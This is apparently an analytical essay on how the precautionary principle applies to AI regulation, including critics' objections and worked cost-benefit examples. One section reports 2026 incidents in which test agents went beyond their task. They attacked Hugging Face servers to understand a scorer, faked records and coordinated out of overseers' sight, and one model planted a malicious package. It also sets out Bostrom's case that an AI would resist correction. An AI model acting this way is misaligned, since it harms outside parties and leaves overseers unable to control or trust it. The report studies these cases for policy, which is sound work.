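# The precautionary principle in AI regulation and the objections of AI developers

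## What the precautionary principle says and how it reached AI policy

The precautionary principle is a rule for public decisions about dangers that scientists cannot yet measure. Its mildest and most widely accepted form is that governments should not delay protection against serious harm merely because the proof is incomplete. The principle developed in environmental law from about 1970. From 2017 on, politicians, scholars and campaigners extended it to artificial intelligence (AI), over objections from think tanks, academics and parts of the AI industry.

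Suppose a regulator must decide whether a company may offer the public a new AI model. Some security researchers think the model would help criminals. Others think a search engine would help them just as much, and nobody has a way to measure who is right. If the regulator restricts a model that would have done no harm, the restriction is a false alarm (a type I error), and people lose the model's benefits. If the regulator permits a model that turns out to be harmful, that is a missed harm (a type II error). More testing can reduce both mistakes, but it takes time, and for any given state of knowledge a stricter rule leads to fewer missed harms but more false alarms. Missed harms are also easier to notice. Oil companies put lead in petrol from the 1920s to the 1990s, and researchers have since documented the damage to children's brains, whereas no one can identify the patients a shelved medicine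 would have cured.

In this report, training is the process in which a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers, often many billions, until its output fits a very large body of examples. The developer is the company or person that builds the model. A deployer puts it to use, as a bank does when it runs its customer service on another company's model. Release is when people outside the developer get access, through a paid service or by downloading the model itself. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

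### From clean air to a rule of EU policy

Sweden arguably passed the first precautionary law, the Environmental Protection Act of 1969. According to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, the act let authorities impose protective measures or a ban without demonstrating that damage would occur, as long as the risk was not too remote. The name comes from the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, a principle used by the drafters of West German clean-air legislation in the 1970s. Bourguignon (2015), in *The precautionary principle*, an analysis for members of the European Parliament, notes that "foresight principle" would be an equally good translation. Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen, whose research appears in *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (1994), traces the idea to a German tradition of good household management, in which citizens, business and the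 state plan ahead together. On her account, the principle began as a style of planning, though its critics now associate it with a ban on new products.

The principle entered international agreements during the 1980s. In 1987 ministers from eight countries met in London for their second conference on protecting the North Sea, where they dealt with substances that are toxic, persist in water and build up in living tissue. Although nobody could show conclusively which discharge had caused which damage, the ministers accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before there was clear proof of a causal link. They set out to cut the amounts entering the sea by roughly half between 1985 and 1995. Their rule for dumping was much stricter. From 1 January 1989, nobody was to dump material in the North Sea unless there was no practical alternative on land and someone could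 show the competent international bodies that the material posed no risk. In practice, that burden falls on whoever wants to dump. The same declaration therefore let governments act against river pollution without proof of harm, but required polluters to prove that dumping was harmless.

Five years later, governments worldwide adopted the milder rule as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment. They may still delay for other reasons, such as expense. States must apply the principle only "according to their capabilities", and it does not specify who must prove what.

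Many campaigners wanted more than that. In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American organisation, brought 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists to the Wingspread conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) sets out their complaint that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left injured people to prove what had injured them. They agreed on a statement that calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and that puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". They also wanted an open and democratic process that would consider every alternative, including doing nothing. The Wingspread Statement has no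 legal force, but it became the standard reference for the stronger reading of the principle, and critics of precaution usually have something like it in mind.

In the European Union the principle did have legal force. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made it a basis of environmental policy without defining it. In 1998 the Court of Justice extended it to human health when it upheld the ban on British beef exports during the mad cow disease crisis, ruling that the EU institutions could protect people without waiting until the reality and seriousness of the risk became fully apparent. The following year the member states' ministers asked for guidelines, and the European Commission responded with its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), still the most detailed official account of how to apply the principle.

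The Commission split the matter into two decisions. The first is whether to act at all. Before officials may invoke the principle, they have to identify a possible harmful effect, evaluate the available science as fully as they can, and find that the evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain to determine. After that the choice is political, since it turns on how much risk a society will accept, and the Commission allowed that the right answer may be to do nothing. The second decision is how to act, and here it laid down conditions:

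- Measures must be proportional to the level of protection that the authorities have chosen, and must not aim at zero risk. A total ban is sometimes disproportionate and sometimes the only possible response.
- They must treat comparable cases alike and be consistent with what the authorities already do in fields where the science is complete.
- Officials must compare the benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting, over the short and the long term. An economic analysis belongs in this where it is feasible, but health takes precedence over economic considerations.
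- Measures stay provisional. They last as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk unacceptable, and officials must review them as research advances.

The Commission refused to give a general rule on the burden of proof. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives already had to show that their products were safe before selling them. For other products, officials could place the burden on the producer case by case.

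Academic critics, whose objections the OECD collects, replied that the Commission had left the hardest matters open. It set no minimum of evidence for invoking the principle and gave little guidance on precautions that create risks of their own. It also assumed that a government can easily lift a precautionary measure when new findings arrive, although a product once treated as dangerous may never recover its reputation. Practice since then partly supports the critics. Cranfield University's *An empirical study of the use of the precautionary principle in EU legislation* compared eight directives and regulations with seven decisions of courts and the Council. The decisions followed the Commission's guidance more closely than the legislation did. The legislation ranged from soft codes of practice that required good evidence of harm to outright bans based on weaker evidence, so knowing that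 a European law "follows the precautionary principle" reveals little about how strict it is or how much evidence it required.

### The parts of the principle and its three versions

The philosopher Per Sandin has found at least 19 published definitions of the precautionary principle. Nearly all of them vary along the same few dimensions, which are easier to compare than the definitions themselves.

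One difference between versions of the principle is how serious the harm must be. The Rio Declaration requires a threat of serious or irreversible damage, while the Wingspread Statement covers any threat to health or the environment.

Versions of the principle also differ in how much evidence they require before action. Bourguignon reproduces a scale that runs from rigorous proof down to a merely attractive hypothesis. The Rio Declaration is at the top, where harm is all but proven. The Swedish environmental code and the French environmental charter are around the middle. The declaration of the third North Sea conference, in which ministers promised in 1990 to act even without evidence of a causal link, is near the bottom, where evidence is only beginning to accumulate. These placements are a matter of judgment, since Rio's phrase "lack of full scientific certainty" would also fit a case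 much weaker than 99 per cent certainty, but they show how widely texts that invoke the same principle can differ. UNESCO's ethics commission set a minimum in a 2005 definition, which required that the harm be "scientifically plausible" and so excluded purely imagined dangers.

Most experts, by Bourguignon's account, think that the principle does not prescribe any particular measure once the evidence has passed the threshold, although people on both sides of the argument tend to picture a ban. According to the European Commission, a research programme or a public warning could count as precaution. The OECD gives the example of a regulator who must decide whether to approve the first steam engine while knowing everything that scientists know today. Faced with global warming, this regulator might well refuse, and society would lose the escape from general scarcity that the engine made possible.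 The OECD suggests that, instead of simply approving or refusing the engine, the regulator could run small trials or approve it on condition of regular reviews of its effects. This advice is sensible for a technology that spreads slowly, as the steam engine did, but harder to follow for software that millions of people can start using in the same week.

The last part is proof, which includes the burden of proof and the standard of proof. People often confuse the two. The burden determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. The standard determines how convincing that side's evidence must be. In a civil trial in England or America, the claimant carries the burden but only needs to show that the claim is more likely true than not. A prosecutor also carries the burden but must prove guilt "beyond a reasonable doubt", which some legal scholars equate with a probability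 above 99 per cent. The burden decides many cases about new technologies because early evidence rarely settles the question. The standard determines whether the side with the burden can ever meet it.

The principle has three main versions. The weak version appears in the Rio Declaration and the strong version in the Wingspread Statement. The super-strong version is usually cited as Brent Blackwelder, of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, formulated it in 2002. It requires authorities to prevent a risky activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

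| | Weak (Rio, 1992) | Strong (Wingspread, 1998) | Super-strong (Blackwelder, 2002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity of harm | Serious or irreversible | Any threat to health or the environment | Significant damage, including to future generations |
| Evidence needed to act | Short of full certainty | Cause and effect not fully established | Any risk whose nature or likelihood is uncertain |
| What follows | No postponing of cost-effective protection | Precautionary measures; costs not mentioned | The activity stays barred |
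| Burden of proof | Open | On the proponent | On the proponent |
| Standard of proof | Open | Open | Proof that no damage will occur |

### One model, three verdicts

An invented case shows how much depends on which version of the principle applies. A developer has trained a model that is unusually good at explaining industrial control systems, the computers that open and close the switches of a power grid. Before release, the developer recruits 40 people with no background in hacking and asks them to attack a replica of a small grid. Half of them are allowed to use the model. Three of these 20 succeed, compared with one of the 20 who work without it. The success rate is three times as high with the model, but the successes are too few to rule out chance. If the model made no difference and four of the 40 people succeeded, three or more of them would be in the group with the model about 30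 per cent of the time. Some experts put the chance that the model leads to a real attack within a year at 1 in 10,000, while others put it at 1 in 100.

Under the weak version, the regulator looks for measures whose benefits justify their cost and does not delay them because experts disagree. Suppose a successful attack would cost $10 billion. A filter that blocks questions about grid controls, combined with some monitoring of users, would cost $2 million and halve the chance of an attack. This is worth the money if that chance is above 1 in 2,500, which covers most of the range the experts give. Keeping the model off the market for the year would remove the danger, but it would cost $200 million in lost benefits and be worthwhile only if the chance were above 1 in 50, which is higher than any of the experts believe. So the developer may release the model with the filter. But the weak version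 gives the regulator no rule for choosing which expert to believe. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, even the filter costs more than it saves, and a regulator inclined to inaction could say so and still follow the wording of the Rio Declaration.

Under the strong version, costs matter less than the burden of proof. The developer has to show that the model is safe, and because three successes against one are inconclusive, the release is delayed. Suppose the developer then adds the filter and repeats the exercise with 300 novices, none of whom succeeds. A statistical rule of thumb is that when an event has not occurred in *n* trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is 1 per cent. A regulator who finds this good enough will allow the release, while one who wants the rate below 1 in 1,000 will ask for about 3,000 novices. Both are applying the Wingspread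 Statement correctly, since it contains no standard of proof, so the developer would be wise to ask which standard the regulator will use before recruiting participants.

Under the super-strong version, neither trial helps. The figure 3/*n* shrinks as *n* grows but never reaches zero, and results from a replica may not hold for a real grid, so no experiment can show that the damage will not occur. The model would be barred permanently, as would almost any other model capable enough to be useful, because the rule requires proof that nothing strangers might do with it will cause such damage.

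All three cases began with the same evidence, a handful of successes and a split among experts, but they differed in how the regulator was to treat ignorance. It therefore seldom helps to be for or against the precautionary principle in AI policy without specifying which version. An argument that refutes the super-strong version may not apply to a rule that only requires installing the filter.

### Precaution, prevention and the weighing of risks

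Prevention deals with dangers that people already understand. If a developer knows from its own measurements that a model reveals private data in one conversation out of every thousand, a duty to fix this is prevention and needs no special principle to justify it. Precaution applies when the probabilities are unknown. Bourguignon distinguishes between uncertainty, when people can name the likely harm but not its probability, and ignorance, when they cannot even name the harm. The grid model is a case of uncertainty. A model with abilities that its developer has not yet discovered is a case of ignorance, and even a cautious regulator has trouble knowing what to take precautions against. The economists Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich offer a distinction that suits AI well, describing prevention as the management of risk and precaution as the management of the wait for better information.

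In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a regulator puts a price on each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and picks the option with the best total. Under the weak version of the principle, the regulator does much the same with rougher numbers, but does not accept the need for more research as a reason to do nothing. The European Commission departed further from ordinary analysis. It wanted the comparison to include matters without a price, such as whether the public would find a measure acceptable, and acknowledged that a society may pay more to protect something it values highly. Under the strong and super-strong versions, cost-benefit analysis no longer decides the matter, which is what attracts their defenders.

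Risk-based regulation differs from precaution. Authorities sort activities by how likely and how severe their harms are, and impose heavier duties as the risk rises. The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes this approach. It requires someone to estimate the risk at least well enough to put an activity in a category, whereas precaution applies when such an estimate is unavailable. The two do mix in practice. A legislator who puts a whole class of systems into the top category before anyone has counted injuries has made a precautionary decision within a risk-based law. A hazard, as distinct from a risk, is a source of possible harm, such as an AI model's knowledge of a power grid's control systems. The risk also depends on who gets access to the model and how well the grid's operators have protected it, so two experts may agree about the hazard while their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a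 hundred.

### The arrival in AI policy

The precautionary principle entered AI policy through robotics. In its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (16 February 2017), the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on robots and AI because it thought the legal and ethical problems called for prompt action at EU level. The resolution included a code of ethical conduct for robotics research. Under the code's heading on precaution, researchers should work "in accordance with the precautionary principle", anticipate how their results might affect safety, and take precautions in proportion to the level of protection, while still encouraging progress. The phrase about proportion comes almost word for word from the Communication of 2000.

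The resolution had little regulatory force. It bound nobody, the code appealed to engineers' consciences, and its precaution clause put no burden of proof on manufacturers. The resolution is notable because it applied the principle to a new subject. European law had applied it first to the environment and then to the health of humans, animals and plants. By 2002 an EU court was describing it as a general principle that also covered public safety, which is roughly the basis for applying it to robots and AI models. Public safety covers a model that helps someone black out a city, but a model that ranks job applicants unfairly would be covered only if the principle were extended again, to fundamental rights. The OECD notes that use of the principle outside environmental policy remains contested.

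Direct calls for precaution soon followed, from Maciej Kuziemski, a technology policy researcher, in 2018 and Aída Ponce Del Castillo of the European Trade Union Institute in 2020. Supporters of precaution worried mainly that by the time science was certain about the dangers of AI, it might be too late to avoid them. In 2019 Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, analysts at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, urged lawmakers to reject the precautionary principle for AI and adopt an "innovation principle" instead. Since 2013, business groups in Brussels had been promoting a milder rule of the same name, which required only that lawmakers assess and address the effects of their proposals on innovation.

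The debate grew much larger in March 2023, when researchers and technology executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. No pause followed. The signatories wanted developers to build such systems only once there was confidence that the risks would be manageable. This is close to the strong version of the principle, which requires evidence of safety before permission is given.

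The principle may not apply to dangers of this kind. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, asked in a post on AI whether the principle offers meaningful help and concluded that it probably does not. The possible harm is grave enough, but most formulations also require some threshold of scientific knowledge, and experts disagree so widely about AI that the threshold may not have been met. The European Commission gave a good reply to this in its Communication of 2000. It wanted officials to take account of a minority view among scientists as long as the minority was credible and reputable, and it cited a ruling by the World Trade Organization's appeal body that disagreement among qualified scientists may itself indicate scientific uncertainty. On that reading, the principle is meant for cases where experts disagree. But disagreement does not make a scenario plausible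 without evidence or sound reasoning, and advocates of precaution still need to provide one or the other for each danger they name.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the boldest legal claim so far, that states are already obliged to regulate AI because it could cause human extinction. According to the paper, experts agree that the probability is above zero but disagree about what it is. The paper argues that this uncertainty cannot excuse inaction, because the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and that the right to life in human rights law turns this into a positive duty to protect people. The argument is weakest on the principle's legal status. Lawyers still dispute whether it binds states in general or is only a guideline that some treaties contain, and Bourguignon describes both positions without choosing between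 them. Even if the paper is right about the principle's status, the treaties such an argument can draw on mostly repeat the wording of the Rio Declaration. A state bound by that wording could not cite scientific uncertainty as its reason for doing nothing about AI, but it would have no duty to make developers prove their models safe.

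## The argument from irreversible harm

Most people who want precaution for AI rely on some version of the same argument:

1. AI could cause grave and irreversible harm.
2. Scientists cannot yet say how likely that harm is.
3. Governments that wait for proof may lose the chance to prevent it.
4. The cost of protection is bearable.
5. So governments should protect people without waiting for proof.

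The conclusion is close to the weak version of the precautionary principle. Putting the burden of proof on developers requires a further premise.

### The charge that the harm is speculative

The blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) groups the ways AI could go very badly into overlapping categories. People could use AI to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack or an attack with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI systems could escape human control and harm or disempower people. A small group could use AI to concentrate power in its own hands. Some of these outcomes are easier to reverse than others. Engineers can restart a power grid, although people may die in the meantime. Nobody can recall a contagious virus.

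Irreversibility matters most when people lose control of an AI system. Druzin and colleagues take their reasoning from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A very capable system is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if nobody switches it off or changes the goal, and if it has more computing power and money. It would therefore have a reason to resist correction even if nobody had given it a hostile purpose. Druzin and colleagues argue that climate policy leaves some room for trial and error, whereas people who lose control of a system more intelligent than themselves may never regain it.

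Critics call the argument from irreversible harm speculative. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Castro and McLaughlin of the think tank ITIF dismissed Elon Musk's warnings about AI as nonsense. They quoted the head of a robotics company, who thought a scientist was as likely to build Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, as someone was to accidentally build the space station from Lego. But they agreed that precaution makes sense for nuclear power, because a mistake there can be catastrophic. They therefore accepted precaution against catastrophes in general but denied that AI could cause one, a factual claim that later evidence can support or undermine.

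A more careful objection comes from prof serious (2026), a chartered engineer, in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*. The engineer accepts safety codes and criminal penalties where a failure has a credible technical basis, but objects to rules based on conjecture about capabilities and uses that nobody can yet assess. The engineer worries that such rules turn a well-publicised fear into a fixed constraint before anyone understands how the harm would come about, yet would let regulators act on evidence from tests and near misses before anyone gets hurt. That is already a kind of precaution, and it leaves open whether AI has produced such evidence.

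The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the most developed version of the objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and regard catastrophic misalignment (a capable system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. One of their reasons is that organisations test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. A system that took its instructions too literally or lacked common sense would fail those tests long before anyone gave it access to anything important.

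### What the break-ins of 2026 show

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise an agent (a model that does a task on its own by running commands on a computer) must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Many of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had meant to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other, but some agents stuck on impossible exercises found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages.

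Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety group, spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents soon worked out how to compute the hidden text for any exercise. But they believed an automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained it through the specified weakness, so they tried to deceive the scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some were willing to ruin their own chances on an exercise to gather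 information for the group.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. By 19 July, agents also had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. They gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face, because the scorer OpenAI used did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

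In September Anthropic published an assessment of four break-ins by its Claude models, also during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers then reran the episode from various points with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming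 the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, in which the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. METR has recorded 44 cases in which agents built by large AI companies defied their users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or falsified their results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

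The incidents are strong evidence that models will sometimes break into systems that nobody told them to attack, and that developers may not anticipate it. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The incidents also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's point about early tests, because OpenAI's agents took access to Hugging Face's servers during the tests, although nobody had decided that they were reliable enough to have it.

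These incidents are not evidence that models want to hurt people or seize power. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination and no attempt at concealment. OpenAI's agents did coordinate and developed ways to falsify records of their actions, but in the cases METR's team saw, they were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than people. The team did not examine whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse, and it had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, whose judgment it considered unreliable. All the models were running with reduced safeguards because the exercises were meant to measure how well they could hack.

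Some commentators think the Hugging Face attack looks more impressive than it was. Willison (2026) relays the observation that Hugging Face is unusually exposed because its business consists largely of running code and models from strangers. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* agrees that the attack should worry security leaders, but not for the reasons OpenAI gives. Both points weaken the attack as evidence of the models' skill, but neither explains why hundreds of agents joined an attack that was outside their task.

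Predicting a catastrophe from these break-ins requires several more assumptions. The models would have to be more capable, have aims that outlast a single exercise, and have access to something lethal or something nobody could switch off. None of that is absurd, and OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot". But the harm so far has been limited, and Hugging Face cut off the agents within days. By the standard prof serious proposes, the near misses of 2026 justify action against agents that escape from test environments. They lend much less support to rules aimed at preventing human extinction, because the case for those rules still rests mostly on reasoning like Bostrom's.

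### Acting on unknown odds

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that every risk is speculative in some sense, but they care about how a probability is derived. An insurer can work out the chance of a car crash from millions of past journeys. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so a "10 per cent chance" of one only expresses how strongly somebody believes it will happen. They prefer to reduce the uncertainty and build resilience, society's ability to absorb many kinds of shock, because drastic measures could backfire if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. A government that acts on probabilities nobody can check may also end up following whoever makes the most frightening predictions.

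The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea of separating out a category of "speculative risk" and giving it low priority. This seems right, because weak evidence about a danger leaves its size uncertain, and a government that treats an uncertain risk as small has in effect made an estimate. The available estimates are not negligible either. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. However, the survey is four years old and measures researchers' beliefs rather than the risk itself.

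*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that, for frontier AI, people cannot even list all the events to which they would want to assign probabilities. A cost-benefit analysis therefore leaves out any outcome that nobody has thought of. In 2025, for example, few people would have listed the risk that a thousand test agents would organise a campaign to understand their own scorer. The paper proposes that analysts systematically construct hypothetical disasters and then examine them, which would make the list longer, though nobody could tell when it was complete.

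So how should anyone choose without probabilities? One answer is to compare only the worst outcomes and pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Philosophers call this rule maximin. Followed everywhere it would be ridiculous, since nobody who obeyed it would ever cross a road. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), borrowed from John Rawls a set of conditions under which it is reasonable:

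- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to distrust the ones they have.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have results that they cannot accept.

Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, so that a merely imaginable disaster does not count.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet when Gardiner's rule is applied to AI as a whole. People with incurable diseases care a great deal about what AI might add to medicine, and governments care about the economic growth it might bring. The rule therefore gives little support to giving up AI altogether, but it works better for smaller decisions. For example, a developer may want to let the public download a model this spring rather than next spring, while some experts think the model could help someone make a pathogen.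 The gain from releasing it a year earlier may be minor compared with the worst case.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reached a similar position, although he is a critic of the precautionary principle. His *Laws of Fear* (2005) is perhaps the most influential attack on the principle, and opponents of AI regulation often cite it. But as Druzin and colleagues point out, Sunstein makes an exception for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. For these he proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators would need less evidence than usual and would leave a large margin of safety, while choosing the cheapest measures that achieve their purpose. A regulator who relies on this exception still has to show that the danger is potentially catastrophic.

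### The value of being able to wait

During the climate negotiations of 1991, when the science was less settled than it is now, Vanuatu's ambassador Robert van Lierop explained why small island states could not wait for conclusive evidence: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the same point in economic terms in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of wild land. An owner who leaves the land alone this year can still develop it next year, but nobody can undo the development. They showed that this asymmetry counts against developing now whenever people expect to learn something useful in the meantime. The extra value of the undeveloped land is called its option value, and it exists even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

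An invented example with two years shows how this works. A developer can release a model for anyone to download, and once people have copies nobody can take them back. The model is worth $8 billion to society in each year that people can use it. There is a 90 per cent chance that it is safe and a 10 per cent chance that it will cause $100 billion of damage in the second year. A year of testing would reveal which. In billions of dollars, the options look like this:

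| | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release for download now | +16 | −84 | +6.0 |
| Test for a year, then release only if safe | +8 | 0 | +7.2 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is better than either releasing the model or banning it, even though it gives up a year of benefits. An analyst who compared only releasing and banning would release the model, since 6 is more than 0. With these figures, waiting is the best option as long as the chance of danger is above about 8.7 per cent.

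The result depends on irreversibility. Suppose the developer could instead offer the model as a paid service, with the same benefits, and switch it off after a year if the tests went badly. That would yield $16 billion if the model were safe and $8 billion if it were dangerous. The expected value would be $15.2 billion, so there would be no reason to wait. Option value is therefore an argument against irreversible steps, and it can favour releasing a model in a form the developer can withdraw.

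The value of waiting also depends on how much the tests reveal. If they caught only half of all dangerous models, waiting would be worth just $2.6 billion, and releasing at once would be better. They would have to catch about 87 per cent for waiting to be the better choice. This strengthens the objection from prof serious, who fears that uncertainty justifies restrictions, which then prevent the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. A government that stops developers from testing loses the information that makes waiting worthwhile. The audits also failed to warn Anthropic about Mythos 5, which suggests that a year of tests may reveal less than supporters of delay hope.

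More uncertainty does not always justify more caution today. *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), by Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich, models a society that consumes something whose harmful residue builds up over time, and that will later learn how harmful it is. The prospect of learning is a reason to consume less until the facts are in, but it is also a reason to consume more now, because people will be able to manage the danger better later. Under a common model of preferences, the first reason outweighs the second only if people's relative risk aversion, a measure of how much they dislike gambles, is below 1, and many estimates are higher. A limit on how much of the residue can be removed strengthens the case for consuming less. The economics therefore supports precaution under certain conditions, and nobody has shown that AI as a whole meets them, though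 fuller models of delay try to quantify the trade-off.

Expected-value calculations assume that society survives to enjoy the average result. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb and four colleagues argued that this assumption fails for ruin, a loss from which no recovery is possible. Suppose each release of a powerful model carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin. One release might seem worth the risk, but the chance that ruin had occurred would be about 10 per cent after 100 releases and about 63 per cent after 1,000. The benefits of the other releases could not make up for ruin, because nobody would be left to receive them. Taleb and his colleagues therefore wanted to reserve the precautionary principle for harms that can spread through a whole system, and to leave local harms to ordinary risk management.

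The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion assumes that the chance of ruin per release stays above some minimum. If developers learn enough from each release to make the next one ten times safer, the total risk never gets much beyond that of the first. Someone also has to decide which technologies can cause ruin at all. Taleb and his colleagues included genetically modified crops, but treated small-scale nuclear power as a matter for ordinary risk management. Castro and McLaughlin thought precaution made sense for nuclear power but not for modified crops, citing a nearly unanimous scientific consensus that the crops are safe. An argument about ruin cannot settle this disagreement. AI software can be copied and spread worldwide, which is a reason to worry about systemic harm, but whether a given model could cause such harm has to be determined from evidence.

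People who would rather react quickly than restrict early can reasonably reply that warnings often precede disasters, and that the break-ins of 2026 were a warning that came before any catastrophe. The engineer prof serious wants an observatory to collect reports of incidents and near misses and pass them directly to bodies with the power to intervene.

The July attack shows how difficult that can be. By OpenAI's account, one of its teams had noticed activity on an earlier message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. They had the package store rebuilt, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests. Agents had a new board running by 8 July, and an alert on 19 July led to the discovery of the attack. OpenAI was monitoring its own computers and had evidence of the problem about six weeks before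 the break-in. An outside regulator would probably have been slower.

Future warnings may also be harder to read. METR found that about 7 per cent of the agent records it examined contained commands that the agent had faked. These were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed better fakes. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour. Waiting for warnings may therefore still work, but it requires investment in detection before the warnings come, which is itself a precaution taken without proof.

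### Whether the cost is bearable

This premise is true of only some measures, and supporters of precaution do not always specify which measures they have in mind. An extra month of testing, a licence for every frontier model and a worldwide halt to training have very different downsides.

The case for inexpensive precautions looks strong after the events of 2026. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. After the July attack, OpenAI restricted internet access, built more isolated environments and spent more computing power on monitoring its models' reasoning. It also delayed its largest reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error from automatic rewards. OpenAI probably would not have done this voluntarily if it had thought the burden unbearable. Brian Jackson of RAND,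 an American research institute, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that such spending can even pay for itself nationally. He considers resilience and risk management core elements of a competitive AI strategy, because disruptive incidents may become a permanent feature of economies that depend on AI. His argument is plausible, but he does not say what any particular rule would cost.

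The objection is stronger against more burdensome measures. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor set out the downsides of measures such as government control over which models a company may release, and propose ways to increase resilience without them. A hospital that can keep working when its computers fail is better off whether an AI agent, a criminal or a careless employee caused the failure, so spending on resilience is worthwhile even if AI turns out to be less dangerous than people fear. Narayanan and Kapoor concede, though, that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, so it is not yet a substitute for restrictions.

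Restrictions can also cause losses that nobody sees by preventing applications from ever being developed, as prof serious notes. Some restrictions outlast their reasons because engineers build them into technical systems that are harder to change than the law. A premise that mentions only companies' compliance costs leaves out most of these losses. If the damage from a false alarm is also large and hard to undo, the argument has to compare two irreversible losses, and irreversibility alone can't settle which one to risk. Sunstein made this point in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), noting that money and effort sunk into precautions are often just as irrecoverable as the harms they guard against.

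### Manson's problem

Some people make the argument without waiting for evidence about its premises. They reason that an AI catastrophe is possible and would be infinitely or incomparably bad, and that this alone justifies preventing it. The philosopher Neil Manson showed what is wrong with this reasoning in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002).

Manson compared the argument to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that one should believe in God even if God's existence is unlikely, since the possible reward is infinite. A standard reply is that one can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers and rewards sceptics, so the infinite stakes cancel out. Imagined catastrophes can cancel out in the same way. If governments halted the training of frontier models, a pandemic that the next model would have helped to stop could kill billions. Or a dictatorship could ignore the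 halt, build the technology alone and rule the world with it. If a catastrophe only has to be imaginable, the argument counts against the halt as much as against continued training. Sunstein's objection that the precautionary principle paralyses those who follow it is broader, since it also covers everyday risks.

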